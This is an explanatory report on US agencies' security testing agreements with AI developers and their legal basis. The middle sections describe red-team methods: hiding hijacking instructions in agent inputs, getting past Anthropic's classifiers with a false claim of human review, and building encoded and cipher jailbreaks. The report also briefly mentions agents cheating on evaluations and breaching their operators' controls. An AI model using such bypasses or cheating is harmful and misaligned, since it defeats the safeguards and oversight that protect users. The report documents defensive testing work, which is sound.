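# Formal Security Cooperation Between Government Agencies and AI Developers, and Its Legal Authority

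## What legal authority means when an agency works with a company

Governments have formal security arrangements with AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some developers let officials test a model or see it before release. Others pass on warnings about attacks, sit on advisory committees, or sign public promises. In the United States, very few of these arrangements rest on a law written for AI. Most depend on the developer's consent, a president's direction to federal agencies, or both.

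An agency's legal authority to do something is the source in law that permits it, such as a constitution, a statute or a contract. An arrangement has statutory backing when its authority comes from a law the legislature has passed. Cooperation can run smoothly for years without statutory backing, but the lack of it affects whether a developer can refuse, how safe the developer's secrets are, and whether the arrangement lasts after the officials who set it up leave.

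### What security covers, and who works on it

One of the four kinds of work that "security" covers here is protecting models from theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without its maker. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told defence and intelligence chiefs to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this help could mean shared information, joint testing and technical support.

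Agencies and developers also look for dangerous capabilities, chiefly by testing whether a model could help someone break into computers or make biological or chemical weapons. They also handle incidents, a category that in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Finally, defenders can use the models to find and fix weaknesses in the software of hospitals, banks and utilities.

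A developer gives up little when an agency helps guard its data centre, but much more when officials examine an unreleased product. Most of the legal difficulty arises from these examinations.

Six US bodies recur:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models and signs voluntary agreements with developers. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began life as the AI Safety Institute.
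- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence service and also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy. The Commerce Secretary invited him in about April 2026 to help manage CAISI, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
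- The Treasury, the finance ministry, leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law, so it meets developers mainly as an enforcer.

In September 2026, Trump ordered all executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some official names changed too, and CAISI became CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still write "AI", although the order applied to them. The order did not apply to newspapers or developers, who can use any term.

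### Five things an agency may do

An agency working with a developer may ask for cooperation, enter into an agreement, protect the information it learns, spend money, or compel the developer to act. How much legal authority it needs depends on which of these it is doing.

Under US administrative law, a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. In 2022 the Court called agencies "creatures of statute", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) takes as its starting point. The rule exists because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make law, and an official who could bind citizens on his own initiative would be making law without Congress.

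An agency does not need express statutory authority for everything it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Can Agencies Take Actions That They Are Not Expressly Authorized by Statute* (2016) explains that the need depends on the nature of the act, and uses federal land as an example. An agency needs a statute to lease land out, because a lease transfers a property interest that the government usually cannot take back during the term, and the Constitution reserves the disposal of federal property to Congress. The same agency can give someone revocable permission to use the land without a statute. Officials have long done so, and Congress has not objected. Cooperation with developers follows much the same pattern. An agency needs more legal authority as it gives more away, limits its own future choices, or takes something from an unwilling company.

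An agency needs the least legal authority when it only asks a developer to do something. If security is already among the agency's tasks, its officials can write to a developer, call a meeting or publish advice, because none of this changes the developer's legal position. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operators' controls. One of the ten is to notify the government. However, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more companies generally needs clearance from the White House budget office, even if nobody has to answer.

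Making an agreement takes a little more authority, because the government makes promises too, and someone must have the power to make them. This is rarely a problem for ordinary purchases. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies generally don't need an express statute to buy goods and services for their own use. Early Supreme Court decisions derived this power from sovereignty or from the duties Congress had assigned, and more recent sources mostly take it for granted.

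A testing agreement doesn't fit this model well, because the agency may not be buying anything. Congress has provided another form, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a statutory contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party. NIST announced that CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit.

Statutes provide much of the protection for information that a developer gives an agency. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request an agency's records, and officials cannot waive that right by promising secrecy. The developer's main protection is the Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such material without legal authorisation. Both laws apply even without a contract, but a contract can add protections, such as limits on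 which officials handle a model. A president cannot add an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act by order, but can set the rules for classifying national-security information, which the Act also exempts.

Spending always requires a law, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. Officials in the nineteenth century got round this by signing contracts for which Congress had appropriated no money. Legislators then felt obliged to pay so that the government would keep its word. In 1870, Congress moved against the practice with the forerunner of today's Antideficiency Act. The current Act bars officials from committing money before it is appropriated, or committing more than was appropriated, unless a law authorises it.

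The restriction matters for AI because testing takes skilled staff, computing power and secure rooms. In June 2026, Trump used Executive Order 14409, on AI security, to tell the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, but he made the order "subject to the availability of appropriations" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

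Compelling a developer means requiring information or conduct under threat of a legal penalty, and the rule about delegated power applies fully here. The FTC can compel developers because Congress gave it power to issue binding regulations, decide cases in-house and sue in federal court. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the ruling as a powerful tool for presidents who want to impose their priorities on such commissions. A president can now put more pressure on the commissioners who decide whether to demand something from a developer, though the ruling did not expand what the FTC may demand.

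### What a president can add

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War a strike threatened steel production, and President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that authority for such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. His position as commander in chief did not authorize the seizure, even in wartime. In 1947 Congress had considered seizure as a way of settling labour disputes and rejected it.

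Courts today rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by how they stand to the will of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, sets out his three categories:

- With authorisation from Congress, express or implied, a president is at his strongest. He has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result may turn on events, and on how Congress has responded to similar acts before.
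- Against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He keeps only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever power Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had laid down procedures for taking over property and Truman had not used them. Presidents have fared better in the twilight category. In 1915 the Court upheld presidential orders reserving public land, although no statute provided for them, after Congress had allowed at least 252 such orders to stand. Congress can also ratify an order after it is issued. The Supreme Court has found ratification even in spending laws that merely referred to the order.

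Jackson's framework has little bearing on a request. A president who tells CAISI to invite developers to submit their models is directing his own officials, and the developers can decline. An order that a developer hand over a model or face a penalty would need a statute or a constitutional power behind it, and Truman's defeat in Youngstown suggests that relying on the Constitution alone would be risky.

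The courts might also read the statute narrowly. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the doctrine did not decide the case. But it has decided earlier cases, and a president who claimed the power to license AI models under an old statute would probably face a challenge based on the doctrine.

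### Statute, regulation, order, memorandum, contract

The documents behind these arrangements can look alike, with seals, signatures and numbered paragraphs. Their legal effects differ a great deal.

| Document | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's approval or over his veto | Everyone it covers, including developers | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
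| Regulation | An agency using power from a statute | Everyone it covers | The agency repeals it, Congress overrides it, or a court sets it aside |
| Executive order | The president | Federal officials and agencies | A president revokes it, a court blocks it, or Congress overrides it where the power was Congress's to give |
| Memorandum of understanding | Two agencies, or an agency and an outside body | Usually nobody, in the sense that a court would enforce it | Either side walks away |
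| Contract | An agency and a company | The parties who signed | It expires, or a party ends it under its terms |

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give public notice before they issue a regulation. Congress passed it in response to courts' concern that, as agencies grew, officials could make binding rules in secret, according to LSU Law Center's *The Delegation Problem*. The procedure is slow, which is one reason officials in a hurry prefer voluntary arrangements.

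A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the order has a narrower reach. Executive orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. They are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed a long order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Presidents also issue proclamations and memoranda, but a document's title matters less than the legal power behind it. Richards found no clear difference in substance between the three forms.

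A memorandum of understanding mostly records who intends to do what. NIST has one with the Energy Department to coordinate research in biotechnology, quantum science and materials design. But a court may treat a document titled "memorandum" as a contract if it contains definite promises exchanged for something of value.

### Five questions for any arrangement

The same questions apply to every mechanism, from a formal contract to a signed pledge:

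1. What creates it?
2. Can a developer refuse?
3. What protects the information the developer hands over?
4. What may the agency do with its findings?
5. What happens if someone breaks the terms, or if the government changes?

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model in six weeks. CAISI's director writes to ask for two weeks' access so her staff can test whether the model could help an attacker get into a power company's network.

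Only the letter creates this arrangement. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated the center as industry's main government contact for testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. That designation organises work inside the government and puts no duty on Larkfield. The company can decline or ignore the letter without breaking any law, though it might hesitate to do so if it hopes to sell to federal agencies.

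Suppose Larkfield writes back at once to agree and sends nothing further for the agency to sign. The Trade Secrets Act and the exemption for confidential business information would protect much of what the company hands over. But the agency would not have promised to keep the model on Larkfield's own servers, limit the number of testers or delete the results, and a careful lawyer would want those promises in writing first.

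During the tests, the model breaks into the simulated network. CAISI can tell Larkfield, and it can probably tell the NSA and CISA too, since no agreement restricts it. It cannot order Larkfield to delay the release. If the company has advertised the model as incapable of such attacks, the FTC might investigate, but it would act under its own statute, not under CAISI's letter.

Larkfield could also cut off access after three days, and CAISI would have no claim against it, because the company never promised two weeks. Larkfield would likewise have no claim if a new Commerce Secretary lost interest and reassigned the testers. A signed contract would give both sides more security, and a change of president would not by itself cancel it. Larkfield would still want to check the termination clause, since a right to leave on thirty days' notice would let the next administration end the arrangement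 almost as easily.

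## Testing agreements between developers and the US government's AI center

A testing agreement is a signed arrangement that lets a government body evaluate a developer's models. It can specify details that a letter from CAISI alone leaves open, such as when officials get the model, what they may do to it and who sees the results. By May 2026, NIST had announced agreements between CAISI and five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither of NIST's two announcements mentioned Meta.

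### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

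Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST also disclosed in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements. The new versions reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policies that the White House released in July 2025.

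NIST announced both rounds of agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders cannot compare the old terms with the new. But its account of their purpose changed from safety research and risk mitigation in 2024 to national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international AI competition in 2026.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. The old address showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Removing the announcement did not itself end the agreements, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that summer that the center was still testing frontier models.

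### How a model goes through testing

Testing starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain the knowledge, and someone could use it after bypassing the refusal, or after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Testers therefore want to know what the model can do without refusals and how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

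Testers need permission to attack a model's safeguards, because the developer's terms of service would otherwise prohibit it. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed a waiver of those terms among the things CAISI gets from its agreements with frontier labs. The waiver allows testers to "jailbreak" a model, which means bypassing its safeguards with a carefully worded request or some other trick.

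Government testers can get much more than an ordinary user account. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also supplied design documents for its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the separate filters that look for harmful requests and answers. Testers could use the scores to see immediately whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to succeeding.

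CAISI uses automated tests to measure models' general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also runs national-security tests for cyber, chemical and biological skills that could help an attacker. A third kind of evaluation covers AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and a browser. CAISI tests whether an attacker can hijack these agents by hiding instructions in material they read. For the hijacking tests, it built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

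Another CAISI system uses evolutionary search to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model. It tries many attacks and develops the more successful ones further. NIST built it because security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. Capability scores can also be misleading. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on standardised evaluations, so testers have to check how an agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

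### The TRAINS Taskforce and classified tests

CAISI does not have all the expertise or the secure facilities that these tests require. It draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began in November 2024 with these members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and AI Office and the NSA
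- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop test methods and assess risks together, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their subjects include nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and the cyber, chemical and biological risks that CAISI also tests for on its own.

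NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out a national security memorandum that President Biden had recently issued. Like an executive order, such a memorandum only directs agencies, so each agency must use its own authority, staff and money.

The agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations only. Most likely, agencies with secure facilities lead the classified work. The NSA also has its own classified benchmarking task under Executive Order 14409.

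A developer that gives CAISI access to a model may also be giving access to much of the national-security establishment. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. According to NIST's slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national-security agencies to use in their own missions. A developer that wanted to keep its results within the Commerce Department would need a term in the agreement requiring that.

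CAISI reports its results to the developer in confidence, and the developer then decides what to change and when to release the model. Testing can continue after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had still not released. This total shows that the agreements are in regular use, but it provides little evidence of their effect because NIST did not break it down by developer or say how many evaluations led to a change.

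### What testers found in 2025

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for a user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system's parts fit together, then attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, these would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

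CAISI's team first thought the traditional software flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, because OpenAI's other defences blocked their use. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the weaknesses. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

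OpenAI says this continued testing led to the discovery, at a time when customers already had the product. The testers might not have made it under an agreement that ended on release day.

Anthropic had government teams test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its Claude models, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic judged a patch too narrow and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Other attacks used ciphers or split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection in response.

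Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and had reason to present the partnership well. But the accounts are specific, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents the collaboration as part of CAISI's assignment from Trump to help protect the private sector from AI security risks. CAISI's share of the credit is harder to determine, because Anthropic describes the American and British teams' discoveries together.

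Less has been made public since then. Transformer reported that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings confidentially, as its agreements provide.

### Memorandum or CRADA

NIST has confirmed the legal form of some of these agreements, but the form of the others is inferred. It described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. In its March 2026 slides, it again listed its agreements with frontier labs as memoranda of understanding, and listed cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and data agreements with a different set of partners. Six weeks later, it announced the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI simply as "agreements".

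| Agreement | Legal form | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Memorandum of understanding | Confirmed by NIST |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, as renegotiated | Probably a memorandum | Inferred from NIST's slides of March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Probably a memorandum | Inferred from the same slides |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | CRADA | Confirmed by NIST |

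The slides appear to count three memoranda with frontier labs, although NIST had publicly announced only two by then. The same line also lists Britain's institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Either the count includes one of these government bodies, or CAISI had an unannounced third agreement.

Even for a memorandum, NIST needs authority to do the work and spend money on it. Two sections of title 15 of the US Code could supply it. Section 272 sets out NIST's general functions and authorises the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take the actions necessary and appropriate to the agency's purposes. The functions include developing ways to test equipment and systems, advising government and industry on technical problems, and entering into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements. Testing a frontier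 model falls well within the section, although Congress did not write it with such models in mind.

Section 278h-1, which Congress enacted at the start of 2021, does concern AI. Under it, NIST must advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST may also support research into measuring whether AI systems are secure and trustworthy, and may set up testbeds with private companies and others to study how such systems fail or how attackers exploit them. The section is the closest thing CAISI has to a statute for its testing, but it does not mention the center or require any developer to submit a model. NIST's announcements cite neither section, so the connection to the testing agreements is inferred from what the sections permit.

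CRADAs have their own statute, section 3710a. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, includes it in a table of NIST's legal authorities. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner carry out specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. Both can contribute staff, equipment and other resources. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner.

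The statute bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect the results of the joint work for up to five years, including from Freedom of Information Act requests, if those results would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them.

That protection could matter a great deal in model testing, because the Act's ordinary exemption for business secrets may not cover all of a report that CAISI's staff write about a model's weaknesses. The exemption covers information the government obtains from outside, and such a report is partly the government's own work. Under a CRADA, NIST could withhold the report for up to five years under a rule written for that purpose. Under a memorandum, it would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for classified information and internal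 deliberations, or argue that the report would reveal the developer's secrets.

The statute also covers inventions. NIST can agree in advance to license or assign to the developer any invention a NIST employee makes during the work, such as a better filter devised while testing the developer's own. It must give the developer the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field, and the government keeps a permanent, free licence to use the invention itself. The developer can keep ownership of inventions its own employees make, but the government normally keeps a free licence to those too. A memorandum has none of these terms unless the parties write them in, though this may not matter to a developer that only wants someone to look for security holes.

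CAISI's known CRADAs and data agreements serve a different purpose from the lab memoranda. NIST listed partners such as METR (which evaluates AI models), the research institute RAND, Scale AI, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. They give CAISI private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading through the economy. More than 290 organisations take part in another CRADA through NIST's AI Consortium. The agreement with OpenMined, which writes software for secure computation between organisations, covers research on privacy, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

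A memorandum can still have legal effects. If a developer waives its terms of service in one, testers may do things those terms would otherwise prohibit, even if no court would enforce the rest of the document. The testers have to stop if the developer withdraws that permission.

### What the agreements leave to the developer

As publicly described, the agreements give CAISI no power to block or delay a release or attach conditions to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI all call the work voluntary. A developer could in principle promise in an agreement to wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model, and a court might enforce that promise if it were definite enough. Neither NIST nor the developers have described such a promise.

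Nobody in the federal government has to act on the findings either. Transformer gives the example of the Commerce Department's 2026 decision to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities, and his office appears to have tested it days before it went offline, but those tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. It came out of a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders, and its legal basis was export-control powers that CAISI does not have.

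CAISI can still affect a release by informing people who have the power to act. A developer may hold back a product because the testers found a serious vulnerability, and another agency may use the findings to act under its own statute. Both outcomes depend on trust in CAISI's work, so its reputation and independence matter more than they would for a regulator with its own powers.

### A center that no statute establishes

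The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The institute continued after Trump revoked that order in January 2025, presumably because NIST's own powers and budget were enough to support it. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) told staff and advisers that the center would remain within NIST.

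Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). According to the same article, the center's core work had stayed largely the same. In autumn 2026, after Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

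Neither change required a vote in Congress, and officials could rewrite the center's tasks as easily as its name. NIST now tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to represent US interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center therefore examines American developers' models for danger and also defends those developers' commercial interests abroad. Congress could set the center's tasks in law, but by late 2026 it had passed none of the bills that would do so.

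The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who gave up his Anthropic equity for the job. The White House had him removed after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent head, and NIST's director was filling in.

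In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the pause would last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

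The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and Britain's institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Guidance continues to appear as well. According to NIST, a draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how far AI increases what a person can do, is open for public comment until February 2027.

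Public reporting on American models has become scarce. In December 2024, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the results for the public, and a longer technical report accompanied it. Since June 2026, the White House's instruction and the confidentiality terms of the agreements have hindered similar reports. Confidentiality and the need for a developer's consent pose little obstacle to reporting on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

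### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, both of whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

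An Associated Press report on November 8, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports may describe the same plan at different stages. They agree on its direction, but the public does not know exactly who now instructs the testers.

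Critics told the AP that politics could affect decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would fill these roles.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But before the planned move, officials had removed a director over his links to one developer and stopped reports from being published. Developers also have reason for concern, and one in a quarrel with the president might hesitate to give an unprotected version of its next model to testers who answer to his staff.

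Others argue that the center would gain prominence, and the Mythos episode supports them. CAISI was then inside NIST, at some distance from politics, and the people who made the decision paid little attention to its tests. A test result that reaches the right adviser in time could do more good than a careful report that nobody with power reads. The argument is strongest when officials want to know the answer. When they have already decided, they can more easily pressure testers who work nearby, and no statute requires the testers to publish or gives them a right to refuse.

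The informal arrangement also has legal limits. The president can tell Commerce officials whom to brief and whose advice to follow. But section 272 gives NIST's powers to the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, so only someone with authority from the department could sign an agreement or commit NIST's money.

Supporters also hope that closer ties would bring the center more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to the AP. Transformer put the center's resources for 2026 at about $15 million, because it had also borrowed $10 million over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The White House can press for a larger budget, but Congress decides.

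## Early government access under Executive Order 14409

CAISI gets access to new models through signed agreements with developers. In Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, President Trump directed other agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, to set up a second way for the government to get early access. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST leads none of the work. The order's early-access provisions are also narrower than CAISI's testing, covering only models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

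Trump had been about to sign a different version of the order. The White House dropped that draft on May 21, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (2026), by Cooper, Cease and colleagues, reports that technology leaders had already assembled for the signing ceremony. Tech Jacks Solutions also cites reports of lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, which the White House has not confirmed. Officials had considered a 90-day government review, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and the final order shortened it to at most 30 days.

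### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary framework for using it.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must maintain a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

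The wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power goes. Under a strict reading, the director determines the threshold, but a later clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to work out with a developer whether a particular model meets it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order gives the director both decisions. In practice, the director probably does make both, since the director's agency has the technical expertise and the secret test.

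A developer cannot apply this definition on its own and has to ask whether its model is covered. State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define covered models by the computing power used in training (Mintz, 2026), which a developer can calculate from its own records. The federal definition also considers only the danger of hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under an agreement.

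Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. It should let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early

A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a covered model before its general release, so that defenders can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order does not define the term or set criteria for choosing partners. Some indication of who might benefit is in its section on federal cyber defence, where Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The developer and the government are supposed to choose partners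 together, but the order has no procedure for resolving disagreements. Since the framework is voluntary, a developer could presumably end a disagreement by withdrawing.

### When the 30 days end

Under the text in the Federal Register, the 30-day period runs up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public release may come much later. Many accounts get this wrong. California Insider, for example, described a government review "30 days before a full public release". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* correctly puts the government first, then trusted partners, then everyone else.

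If Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the first section, plans to give its model to a group of banks and hospitals on October 1, the government could have access from September 1. The order sets no interval between the release to that group and the public release, so Larkfield might open the model to the public on October 15 or wait until January. Officials could know about the model's abilities for months before the public can use it. The 30 days of early access are a maximum, so Larkfield could offer the government only five days.

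### Protecting the model

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. This list covers most of a developer's likely legal concerns but gives no details. The framework or a separate agreement has to specify who may handle the model, whether it stays on the developer's servers, and when officials delete their copies and notes.

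The requirements also apply only to the government's access. The clause on trusted partners lists no similar requirements, so a developer that wants to stop a bank from passing on its access needs to prohibit this in its contract with the bank.

The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for malicious actors. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, their training data and the results of their own red-teaming, so they may end up providing much more than access to the models.

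### If a developer declines

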